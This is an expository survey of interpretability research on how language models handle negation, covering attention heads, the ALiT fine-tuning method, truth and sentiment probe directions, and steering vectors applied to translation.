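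Some of the difference in how negation affects the category and candidate spaces could also come from depth. In the tests of Gemma 3-12B, the category space was in layer 27 and the candidate spaces were in layers 38 to 44. If Yoon and colleagues measured the effect of negation in those same layers, the category might be stable at layer 27 because the later layers haven't acted yet. They also caution that a small change in the category space doesn't prove that the model still uses the information there.

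They contrast their results with research suggesting that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. The mouse movements towards the negated adjective fit this description, although Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that later research doesn't support two strictly separate steps. In Gemma, reduced attention to "Spain" weakens "Madrid" before the model has fully retrieved it, so the model doesn't seem to retrieve "Madrid" first and then reject it. The effect still depends on the content, since the same change in the question about France would weaken "Paris".

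Instructions such as "do not mention X" might work differently. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model has to activate a concept to suppress it, which could make the model more likely to mention it. Because X is in the prompt, reading the instruction may be enough to activate the concept. The question about Spain doesn't contain "Madrid", so a model can avoid much of the activation by not recalling it.

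### Do the studies disagree?

Zhou and colleagues find that models mainly build an alternative, while Yoon and colleagues describe models suppressing the negated answer and favoring certain alternatives. The prompts could explain much of this difference. "Not gas" leaves two familiar options, solid and liquid, which a model could easily learn to associate with the phrase. But "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city, so the model has no familiar concept to build. It makes sense for a model to build an alternative in the first case and give a habitual answer in the second.

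The studies could also be describing the same process in different terms. Suppose a category head raises the scores of "solid", "liquid" and "gas", while a retrieval head stops supporting "gas". The combined attention output would have "solid" and "liquid" at the top, and the method of Zhou and colleagues would count this as construction. But it is closer to suppression, because the output contains a category with one member missing and nothing that represents "not gas" as a unit.

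The two studies also examined different models and layers. Zhou and colleagues used base versions of Llama and Mistral and labeled attention outputs around the middle layers. Yoon and colleagues mostly used an instruction-tuned Gemma and looked at components in its second half. A model could build a rough representation of the alternatives in the middle layers and select a particular answer in later ones.

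A good test would vary the negated word Y within one category, using "not gas", "not solid" and "not liquid". If the model constructs the alternatives, each phrase should increase support for the other two states but not for the negated one. If the model defaults to one state, such as "solid", support for that state might rise in all three cases. Replacing "not" with "indeed" in the same prompts would show how much support comes from the category alone. Neither study includes this comparison.

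### One head as a gate

Head 13 in layer 31 (L31H13) is the clearest example of how a retrieval head can reduce its support for an answer. It passes on information from a word such as "Spain" in proportion to its attention to that word. Negation affects these paths mainly by lowering that attention, so the head acts as a gate, passing on less of the same kind of information.

Yoon and colleagues compared factual questions where Gemma 3-12B changed its answer with questions where it repeated the original one. The head's attention to the answer words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the answer changed, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated it. In the formula h′ = h − g(p)c, the gate removed about 76% of the contribution when the answer changed and 55% when it did not.

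For 150 questions, the model changed its answer after some forms of negation, such as "isn't", and repeated it after others. Within these questions, the head put 16.2% of its attention on the answer words when the model repeated its answer and 8.5% when the model changed it, so the difference isn't just due to some questions being harder.

A fixed shift could stop an attention head from promoting the negated answer, even though that answer differs between questions. A head sets its attention by taking the dot product of a query vector q at the last position with a key vector k at each earlier token, then passing the results through a softmax. If "not" adds the same vector n to q in every question, the score for a token changes by n·k. The keys for "Spain" and "France" may share a component that marks them as the subject of the question. In that case, n could reduce attention to either word,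 and the head would stop promoting Madrid in the question about Spain and Paris in the question about France.

The required shift is modest. Lowering the scores of the answer words by δ relative to all other tokens multiplies the attention odds a/(1 − a) by exp(−δ). Reducing attention from 36.3% to 8.6% requires a δ of about 1.8. The smaller drop in attention in failure cases corresponds to a δ of about 1.1. These figures are rough because they treat averages as if they came from a single prompt.

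Yoon and colleagues found that subtracting the average effect of "not" at the last position also partly reversed the changes in later attention. This suggests that a shared signal controls the gate, although other changes at that position could contribute. They didn't test the query separately.

L31H13 has very little influence on its own. Restoring what it collects from the answer words undid only 0.8% of the effect of negation and made the original answer about 14% more likely. Its weaker response in failures therefore can't be the main reason the model repeats the answer, and may be a sign that negation had less effect throughout the model.

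### Strengthening the response in failed cases

If a model repeats its answer because its response to "not" is too weak, strengthening that response should help. Yoon and colleagues tested this on factual questions that each model had answered correctly, but for which it gave the same answer under negation. They chose the five attention heads whose attention to the answer words normally falls most under negation, and removed everything these heads collected from those words. In a separate test, they doubled the effect of "not" on 256 neurons. The table shows how often the models still repeated the original answer.

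| Model | Five heads closed | Neuron changes doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% |

Without the edits, every figure would be 100%. In all four models, the combined edit helped much more than the same edit to random components, by 40.9 percentage points in Gemma 3-12B. Many failures are therefore close enough to success that strengthening the model's own response can change the answer.

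The retrieval heads are only a small part of the problem. Closing the gate completely in five heads corrected about 5% of the failures in Gemma 3-12B and 3% in Llama. Other heads might retrieve the same answer, or support for it might come from somewhere else. The neurons had a larger effect, but this measure counts any change of answer as a success, even a change to the wrong kind of reply. In the earlier experiment, doubling the neurons' response made suitable alternatives less likely.

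Yoon and colleagues tested whether negation fails because the answer words support the original answer more strongly. They ran the affirmative questions with and without the selected paths from those words, and measured how much removing the paths lowered the original answer's log-probability. If this explanation were right, the drop would be larger for questions where negation later failed. In Gemma 3-12B, the average drop was smaller for those questions, at 0.047 compared with 0.084 where negation succeeded, but the difference was too uncertain to show a trend. The drop was also smaller for failures in the other three models, clearly so in Gemma 3-4B.

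The models repeat answers more often when they are more confident, but this experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence comes from retrieval through these heads. It could also come from shortcut heads, which support the original answer regardless of "not". Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown stronger retrieval to be the cause.

### Training a stronger response

Yoon and colleagues used the link with confidence to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores and exaggerates it until another answer wins. The target scores for a negated prompt are

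z_target = z_orig + β(z_neg − z_orig),

where z_orig and z_neg are the untrained model's scores without and with "not". When β is 1, the target equals the model's existing scores. ALiT chooses the smallest β of at least 1 that puts some other token ahead of the original favorite by a margin m. This margin is the lead that the favorite had over its closest rival in the affirmative prompt, so a more confident answer needs a larger reversal.

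Suppose that Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 without "not", and that they score 8 and 7 with it. The model still answers "Madrid". The original lead was 4, so the target has to put Paris ahead by 4:

(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, which gives β = 8/3.

The target scores are then about 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris. If Madrid had started at 12 and "not" had the same effect, β would have to be 4. ALiT keeps the direction of the model's own response to "not" and changes only its strength, without specifying that Paris is the right alternative. If that response never puts another answer far enough ahead, ALiT either stops at a maximum β of 20 or leaves the target unchanged.

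The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs of prompts from PopQA, one of the two factual benchmarks. They also penalized changes to its answers on affirmative prompts. They compared ALiT with three standard methods, which had the same penalty:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give an answer taken from another question of the same type, such as another country's capital.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer.
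- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer an answer from another question to the original one.

The table shows results on PopQA test questions and, after each slash, on the five other benchmarks. Diversity is the fraction of answers that differ from the most common one, averaged over question types.

| Method | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
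| No extra training | 58.1% / 46.9% | 99.7% / 96.6% | 90.9% / 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% / 85.0% | 99.9% / 97.6% | 86.5% / 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% / 86.5% | 100.0% / 99.1% | 8.0% / 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.9% / 89.4% | 54.0% / 57.7% | 75.2% / 84.5% |
| DPO | 100.0% / 99.2% | 42.8% / 52.6% | 73.6% / 83.7% |

ALiT nearly eliminated repeated answers on PopQA and greatly reduced them elsewhere. Accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, and the average score on four tests of general ability fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

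Unlikelihood training and DPO produced even fewer repeats, but about half of their new answers were of the wrong kind. Unlikelihood training penalizes the original answer without providing a replacement. DPO provides a suitable alternative, but it rewards only the difference in likelihood between the two answers, so the model can satisfy it by making the original answer extremely unlikely.

Supervised fine-tuning is the most revealing comparison. On PopQA, the fine-tuned model gave its most frequent answer to each type of question about 92% of the time. The training answers were taken roughly at random from other questions, so nothing linked a particular alternative to a particular country, and the model apparently learned one stock answer for each category. This was enough to change 96.8% of its answers, so a model can pass most negated questions by giving a fixed answer, without excluding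 anything.

The weakness appears when the original answer is also the model's habitual answer under negation. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers in these cases from 34.2% to 18.8%, while raising it from 53.2% to 94.8% in all other cases. ALiT raised both rates, to 40.2% and 67.1%. These two figures are hard to reconcile with ALiT's overall results, since any average of them would be below 85.0%. Yoon and colleagues may have weighted the benchmarks differently in this breakdown, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

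ALiT's success suggests that many failures occur because the model's response to negation is too weak. Exaggerating that response produced suitable alternatives without any examples of them, which would be unlikely if the response contained no useful information. This doesn't show that the model learned to exclude the original answer, because exaggerating the response also exaggerates the model's tendency to give its habitual answer. ALiT helped less when the habitual answer was wrong, which suggests that this problem remains. The evaluation also used the same four forms of negation as the training, so it can't show whether the improvement extends to double negation or differences in scope.

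## What happens to truth and sentiment directions when a sentence is negated?

The previous experiments traced how "not" affects a model's answer. Negation also allows a different test, because it reverses the truth value of a factual statement and often reverses sentiment, as in "I don't like you". If a model represents truth or sentiment along a direction, adding "not" to a sentence should move the sentence's activation along that direction from one side to the other.

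### Training a truth probe

Researchers usually train a truth probe as follows:

1. Collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on one statement at a time and save the residual stream at the last token, usually the full stop, in a chosen layer. This token can draw on the whole sentence through attention.
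3. Fit a classifier to the saved activations, for example P(true) = σ(w·(h − m)). Here m is the average activation in the training set, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability, and the learned vector w is the truth direction.
4. Test the classifier on statements that it hasn't seen.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network this way on affirmative statements only, and it classified statements accurately. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this probe and another method on LLaMA 30b and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on the same kinds of statements with "not" inserted. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

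A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities could detect whether the city and the country belong together, as Paris and France do, rather than whether the statement is true. The two features always match in these statements, so the training data can't distinguish them, however good the classifier is. They differ in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though Paris and France belong together.

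Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic solved the problem, and that the probe also worked on other topics. This left open whether the model has a single truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements.

### Two directions in one plane

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that a general truth direction exists alongside one that reverses under negation. They mainly studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, using statements about six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. Their model of an activation is

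a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the "polarity-sensitive" one. The average μ is different for each topic, and also for the affirmative and negated statements within a topic.

The table gives the values for four statements about Paris.

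| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G and t_P by least squares, which picks the vectors that minimize the squared difference between the formula and the real activations. They then tested the directions on a topic left out of the estimation and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

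The general direction t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, which means that t_P almost always scored false negated statements higher than true ones.

To check that two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each topic's mean activation, averaged the results separately for true and false statements, and applied principal component analysis to these averages. The first two components explained over 60% of the variance in the averages and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P. Adding German translations and sentences with "and" or "or" revealed no important third component. But the two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so truth is a small part of what the model represents at the last token.

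The same method also detected lies fairly well. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on the simple statements and tested it on replies that Llama gave while playing roles such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It classified about 94% of 104 unambiguous replies correctly. However, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can still perform poorly in chat settings.

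### Why an affirmative probe fails

The formula explains the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. For affirmative statements, p = 1, so the activation is μ + τ(t_G + t_P). The average true statement differs from the average false one by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained on these statements will point roughly along

w = t_G + t_P.

For negated statements, p = −1, and the difference between true and false is 2(t_G − t_P). Along w, this comes to

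2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

This holds for any angle between the two directions because the cross terms cancel. If the directions are perpendicular, the gap between true and false affirmative statements is 2(|t_G|² + |t_P|²). The next table shows three examples of this perpendicular case.

| \|t_G\|² | \|t_P\|² | Gap, affirmative | Gap, negated | Result on negated statements |
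|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 | Works, with a smaller gap |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | Chance |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | −4 | Inverted |

The probe is equally accurate on affirmative statements in all three cases, so that accuracy doesn't predict how it will do on statements with "not".

This calculation predicts which way the probe will err but not how accurate it will be, because accuracy also depends on how widely the activations are spread. A trained classifier may also tilt away from t_G + t_P to avoid directions that vary for unrelated reasons. Even if the probe ranks negated statements correctly, it may need a different cut-off for them because their average μ is different. Bürger and colleagues account for this by giving their classifier a separate direction for polarity.

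### What the polarity-sensitive direction measures

In the table of statements about Paris, τp is +1 whenever the statement mentions France and −1 whenever it mentions Australia. It is the truth value of the claim with "not" removed. This is a reading of the algebra, and Bürger and colleagues don't describe t_P this way, but it makes the formula easier to interpret. Let x be the truth value of the affirmative claim. Then τp = x and τ = xp, and the model becomes

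a ≈ μ + xp t_G + x t_P.

Adding "not" changes p from +1 to −1 and leaves x alone. The activation therefore changes by

(μ_neg − μ_aff) − 2x t_G.

The part in brackets is the same shift for every statement on a topic. The rest reverses the sign of the t_G coefficient, which moves true claims one way and false claims the other. The t_P coefficient doesn't change, so it still indicates whether the original claim was true.

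Bürger and colleagues also tested comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", and the result doesn't fit this reading. These sentences are affirmative, so x and τ are equal, and true and false comparisons should separate along both directions, but they separated only along t_G. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't treat every sentence as either affirmative or negated.

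t_P may instead measure whether the words in a statement are associated with each other. Paris and France are closely associated, but there is no similar link between fifty-one and sixty-seven, so the model has to work out the comparison another way. "The city of Paris is outside France" would help decide between these explanations. It has no "not" and is false, so x is −1. If t_P measures association, this sentence should be on the same side as "The city of Paris is in France".

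### Changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of 32, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer model. They trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on the negated versions.

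The probe was nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it systematically labeled true ones false and false ones true. In the middle layers, it worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

The lengths of the two directions account for this. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. If the directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to |t_G|² and |t_P|², so we can use them directly in the formula for the gap. The last row below uses this method and is only approximate.

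| | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share explained by t_P | about 38% | about 33% | falling |
| Share explained by t_G | about 10% | about 33% | larger than t_P's |
| Predicted gap for negated statements, relative to affirmative ones | −0.58 | 0 | positive |

At layer 7, adding "not" hardly changes the truth-related part of the activation, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have nearly the same value there, apart from any shift in the average. By the later layers, t_P has faded and negation reverses most of what remains. The two directions happen to be equally strong at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transition in the model's processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions.

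Their claim that the early probes mainly capture "sentence polarity" can't be quite right. Every statement in the probe's training set was affirmative, so polarity alone couldn't have separated the true ones from the false ones. The early layers contain something closer to x, the truth of the claim without "not", or to the association between the city and the country.

The timing agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found in the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, where attention carried the negation to the last position around layer 14, close to where t_G overtakes t_P. If the information about "not" reaches the full stop mostly in these layers, the model can't compute the truth of the whole statement there much earlier. The two studies used different prompts, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

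The truth direction depends on the prompt as well as the layer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. With the question but without "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the original ones.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether probes give coherent results when a statement follows an affirmed or negated premise. Poulis and colleagues report that adding a premise can change a probe's output. A probe trained on isolated sentences may therefore measure something slightly different in a conversation.

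### Do better models have a more consistent truth direction?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure under negation is due more to the language model than to the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models and the same six topics. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

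The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same results for each model's chat or instruction-tuned version. They succeeded on five topics in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The four types of probe also gave similar results to one another in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation.

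The trend is clear, but it may reflect the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues tested each model at a single layer, 12 or 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. That is about where t_G and t_P are equally strong in the instruction-tuned model, so small differences between topics could push the AUROC to either side of 0.5. Success on four of six topics is unsurprising there, and a test a few layers later might well have succeeded on all six. The larger models may have progressed further by the layer that Bao and colleagues chose.

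The choice of layer is especially doubtful for Llama-2-7B. Bao and colleagues looked for the layer that separated true and false statements most clearly, but in this model the separation had a clear peak only for statements about Spanish words. Results for every layer would show whether the weaker models never develop a consistent truth direction or develop one in a later layer.

A model can also have a general truth direction even when an affirmative probe fails. Bürger and colleagues found one in the chat version of Llama-2-13B, where Bao and colleagues' probes failed on two topics. In the formula, an affirmative probe fails when t_P is at least as long as t_G, which can happen even if t_G separates the statements perfectly. Both explanations are partly right, because the training data leaves the probe unable to distinguish the two directions, and the model and layer determine how much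 this matters.

With a cut-off of 0.5, chance performance and inversion also count as the same failure. A probe with an AUROC of 0.5 gives no useful information about negated statements, while a probe with an AUROC of 0 would be perfect if its labels were swapped.

Bao and colleagues showed that the probes don't create the truth direction themselves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the probes on statements about animals. On new statements, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

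### Truth as an XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". A statement's truth is the XOR of whether its underlying claim is true and whether the sentence negates that claim. "Paris is not in Australia" is true because the claim that Paris is in Australia is false and the sentence negates it. If only one of these changed, the statement would be false.

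When features take the values +1 and −1, XOR is multiplication, up to a sign. This makes it hard to say which features are basic, because a statement's truth is the product of the claim's truth and the polarity (τ = xp), and the claim's truth is also the product of the statement's truth and the polarity (x = τp). Bürger and colleagues write the model in terms of τ and p, so t_P seems to be the direction for a combined feature. If the model is written in terms of x and p instead, t_G is the direction for the combined feature. The activations at layer 12 are the same under both descriptions.

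x is already prominent at layer 7, where τ, the truth of the whole statement, is still faint. This favors treating x as basic, because a model that computed τ first and then combined it with polarity to get x should show the opposite order.

No weighted sum of x and p equals xp, so a linear probe that reads the truth of both affirmative and negated statements must be relying on some earlier nonlinear step. But that step needn't be a mechanism for negation. Suppose a ReLU unit receives x + p. Its output is 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise, which can be written as

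ReLU(x + p) = (1 + x + p + xp)/2.

A single unit that adds the two features therefore also produces some of their product. A probe could read many products of features from an MLP layer this way, even if the model doesn't use them.

Researchers could check for this by comparing truth with products that have no obvious use, such as the product of x and whether the city's name has more than two syllables. If a probe reads such products just as easily, its success with negation is weak evidence of how the model handles "not". The growth of t_G in the middle layers suggests that truth isn't just a by-product, but this comparison would be stronger evidence.

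### Sentiment at the negated word

The change can be studied more closely with sentiment, because a word such as "like" has a sentiment before the model combines it with "not". Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) used short film reviews with positive or negative adjectives to look for a sentiment direction in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. They then tracked each word's position along that direction through the layers of GPT-2 Small.

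Tigges and colleagues give the example "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the first layers, "fail" and "doubt" were negative and "like" was positive. A few layers later, all three had changed sign. The researchers compared the first and tenth layers on 27 examples of this kind, using three methods of finding the sentiment direction.

| Method | Examples where the sign changed | Median size of the flip, relative to the initial value |
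|---|---|---|
| Distributed Alignment Search | 96% | 107% |
| K-means clustering | 96% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |

The last column presumably gives the size of the new value as a percentage of the old one, because a total change of only 69% couldn't reverse the sign. If so, a word that starts at +1 typically ends at −0.69 along the k-means direction and at −1.07 along the Distributed Alignment Search direction.

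Two of the three figures fit Hermann and colleagues' proposal that negation both reverses and shrinks a value. However, changing only the method moves the result from well below 100% to just above it, and activations can also grow or shrink between layers for unrelated reasons. The 27 examples therefore can't show whether the reversed sentiment is weaker.

"Fail" and "doubt" moved in the positive direction and "like" moved in the negative direction, which is evidence against a constant shift, since adding the same vector to all three would have moved them in the same direction. The sentiment axis might have reversed between the layers, but Tigges and colleagues could check this by measuring the same words in affirmative sentences, where the sign should stay the same.

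The result is surprising for GPT-2 Small, which Tariq and colleagues found performed close to chance on artificial tests of negation. Perhaps "don't like" and "never fail" occur often enough in ordinary text that the model has learned the sentiment of each whole phrase, much as it has for "dislike". It would then show a sign change on these phrases without having a general way to negate a word. One could test this by introducing a made-up word with a clear sentiment and negating it, as in "A blick is a wonderful treat. This is not a blick."

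It's also uncertain whether the model uses the reversed value. Tigges and colleagues showed that sentiment directions affect output. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the sentiment value between positive and negative film reviews changed the model's classification in up to 53.5% of pairs. But this experiment didn't test negation separately, and the measurements at "fail" and "like" were only observational. One could test this by replacing the value at "like" in "I don't like you" with its value from "I like you" and checking whether the model continues the text differently.

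### The operation behind a sign change

The results for both truth and sentiment look like a reflection, which reverses one component of an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. In Llama, the coefficient of t_G changes sign and the coefficient of t_P stays the same. But the reflection describes how the activations for two separate sentences differ, one with "not" and one without. When the model processes "Paris is not in France", it has no activation for "Paris is in France" to reflect.

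At least three processes would leave the same value along t_G:

- The model first adds x t_G, as if the sentence were affirmative, and a later component adds −2x t_G if it contains "not".
- One component adds x t_G only in affirmative sentences, and another adds −x t_G only in negated ones.
- The model stores the claim's truth and the polarity separately, and an MLP layer multiplies them and writes the result along t_G.

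A probe applied after these steps can't distinguish them because it only measures their sum. Researchers could learn more by taking the truth direction from a late layer and measuring activations from several earlier layers along it. If the model corrects an affirmative value, negated statements should start on the wrong side of t_G and then cross over. If it computes the product directly, they should start near zero and move straight to the correct side.

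Poulis and colleagues trained a new probe in each layer, and the early and late probes point in different directions. The change from inverted to correct results therefore doesn't mean that activations crossed over along a fixed axis. The fading of t_P and the growth of t_G seem to fit the direct product better.

The evidence that the model overwrites an earlier value is stronger in GPT-2. The word "like" is already positive in the first layer, and each layer can only add to the residual stream, so later components have to add a larger negative amount to make the value negative. This amount must depend on the word, but it could come from a general rule for negation or from a stored phrase.

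Copying only the polarity signal from one run to another would give more direct evidence than any of these measurements. Researchers could copy it from "Paris is not in France" into the run on "Paris is in France" before layer 12, then check whether the coefficient of t_G changes sign in a later layer and whether the model now classifies the statement as false.

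## Can adding or subtracting one direction flip a negation?

Steering adds or subtracts the average difference between many negated sentences and their affirmative counterparts. Because it uses an average, it tests how models negate less precisely than copying a polarity signal from one sentence into another would. In translation, steering successfully adds or removes "not" in most cases. In question answering, subtracting a similar average restores the original answer in about half of cases at best, and much less often in some models.

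*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models decline requests, sets two separate tests for a reliable steering direction: adding it should produce the behavior, and deleting an activation's component along it should suppress the behavior. The experiments on negation differ slightly, because they subtract a fixed multiple of the direction instead of deleting the component. Subtraction is arguably the better choice here. If affirmative sentences sit at +1 on a polarity axis and negated ones at −1, deleting the component leaves a sentence at 0, which is neither, while subtraction can move it to the affirmative side.

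### A direction from 150 pairs

Nguyen and colleagues tested both operations in six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models translated sentences from English into Vietnamese, and from Vietnamese, French and Chinese into English.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote 350 pairs of short sentences in each language. The two sentences in a pair had to be identical except for the negation, so the English ones use only forms of "be" or verbs such as "can" and "will". Adding one word turns "She is at the store" into "She is not at the store". Negating "She likes the store" would also add "does" and remove the "s" from "likes", and the average difference would then include those changes.

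The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model each sentence with an instruction to translate it, and save the residual stream at two places: the first token of the negated verb or adjective, and the last token of the sentence, which is usually the full stop.
2. For each layer and place, average the differences over 150 pairs to get the negation direction d.
3. On 100 other English pairs, try layers between 10% and 55% of the way through the model, and keep the one combination of layer and place that works best.
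4. Compute a direction for each language at that layer and place, and choose a strength of 2, 4 or 6 for it, separately for adding and removing negation.
5. Measure the results on 100 new pairs. The edit applies to every token of the source sentence, but not to the instruction or to the translation as the model writes it.

Each negated verb or adjective appears in only one of the three sets, so a direction can't score well on the final test just by fitting particular words. In all six models, the negated word worked better than the end of the sentence, and the best layer was roughly a third of the way through the model, such as layer 10 of 32 in Llama 3.1-8B and layer 17 of 48 in Gemma 3-12B.

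An edited translation counted as a flip if it met four conditions:

- It had the intended polarity, according to rules that look for negation markers.
- It was in the requested language.
- It had between 2 and 200 words, and at least 30% of its tokens were different from one another, which excludes endless repetition.
- It scored at least 30 out of 100 on chrF, a measure of overlap in short strings of characters, against the model's own translation of the opposite sentence.

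The last condition compares the model with itself, so a model is not penalized for translating poorly. The researchers also excluded sentences whose polarity the model got wrong without any edit. This removed very few sentences, except among the negated Chinese ones, where 89 to 97 of 100 remained.

A translation could lose part of its content and still reach a chrF score of 30, so three people judged the edited outputs of Gemma 3-4B without seeing the automatic rules' verdicts. They agreed with the rules in 96.5% of 800 cases. The rules wrongly accepted one output and wrongly rejected 27, so the automatic flip rates for this model are, if anything, slightly too low.

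### Flips within a language

The table gives the results for each source language. The first number in each cell is the percentage of affirmative sentences that came out negated, and the second is the percentage of negated sentences that came out affirmative.

| Source language | Gemma 3-1B | Gemma 3-4B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9 / 77.0 | 98.0 / 88.0 | 99.0 / 95.0 | 90.9 / 92.7 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 94.9 / 91.0 |
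| Vietnamese | 65.0 / 81.8 | 83.0 / 95.9 | 93.0 / 97.0 | 78.0 / 95.9 | 97.0 / 93.9 | 86.0 / 74.5 |
| French | 82.0 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 94.0 | 84.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 98.0 | 95.0 / 98.0 | 87.0 / 95.0 |
| Chinese | 85.0 / 95.5 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 98.0 / 96.9 | 97.0 / 95.7 | 99.0 / 94.5 | 95.0 / 95.8 |

Adding negation worked in 60% to 99% of cases, and removing it worked in 74.5% to 100%. Across five attempts with random vectors of the same length, the median success rate for adding a negation was 0% in every model and language. Random vectors removed a negation in at most 8% of cases.

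This small difference between the two controls matters because almost any disturbance can make a model drop a "not", but a model won't insert one in the right place by accident. High rates of addition are therefore stronger evidence that d carries information about negation than high rates of removal are.

The success rate can depend heavily on the steering strength. In layer 4 of Gemma 3-4B, adding the English direction produced a negation in 9.2% of cases at strength 2, 96.9% at strength 4 and 67.3% at strength 6. Removal was much less sensitive to strength, with rates of 81%, 86% and 80%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of strength made little difference. The researchers chose strengths on one set of sentences and reported results on another, so a lucky choice shouldn't have inflated the rates in the table.

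How well steering works also depends on the layer, more than one might expect from probe accuracy. A linear probe read polarity perfectly in the middle layers and did well across a much wider range of layers than the range where steering worked best. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a reminder that a property can be readable in a layer without being easy to control there.

### When the translation has no "not"

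Deleting "not" from a translation is a small change, and a skeptic could suspect that the edit only affects whether the model writes that one word. Some of the Chinese sentences help here. The models had translated them with an antonym or a negative prefix, so the rules found no negation marker and left them out of the flip rates. Nguyen and colleagues looked at these by hand. One example from Qwen3-4B, with the negation direction subtracted, is:

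- Before: "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion."
- After: "We want to participate in the discussion."

In another case, "rarely" became "often". The six models produced 44 such translations, and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 30, or 68.2%. It reversed 16 of 18 for the three Gemma models but only 11 of 22 for the two Qwen models. These numbers are small, and the same Chinese sentence may appear under several models.

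These cases show that steering can change which content word a model chooses, but not that it works on input words with negation built in, such as "unwilling". Every Chinese sentence contained the explicit marker 不, and only the English translation expressed the negation through such a word. The study extracted and tested its directions only on sentences with explicit markers, so it remains open whether the same direction would turn an English "unwilling" into its opposite.

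### From one language to another

French puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it, while Vietnamese and Chinese put a single marker before it. If d encoded only the spelling or position of a marker, a direction from one language should fail in the others.

The English direction usually worked in other languages too, adding negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removing it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and source language. Averaged over all pairs of different languages, the rates ranged from 80.0% to 95.1% for addition and from 79.7% to 94.7% for removal, depending on the model. In three models, the researchers also tested the English direction on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which they hadn't used to choose any settings. It added negation in at least 85.6% of cases and removed it in at least 88.0%.

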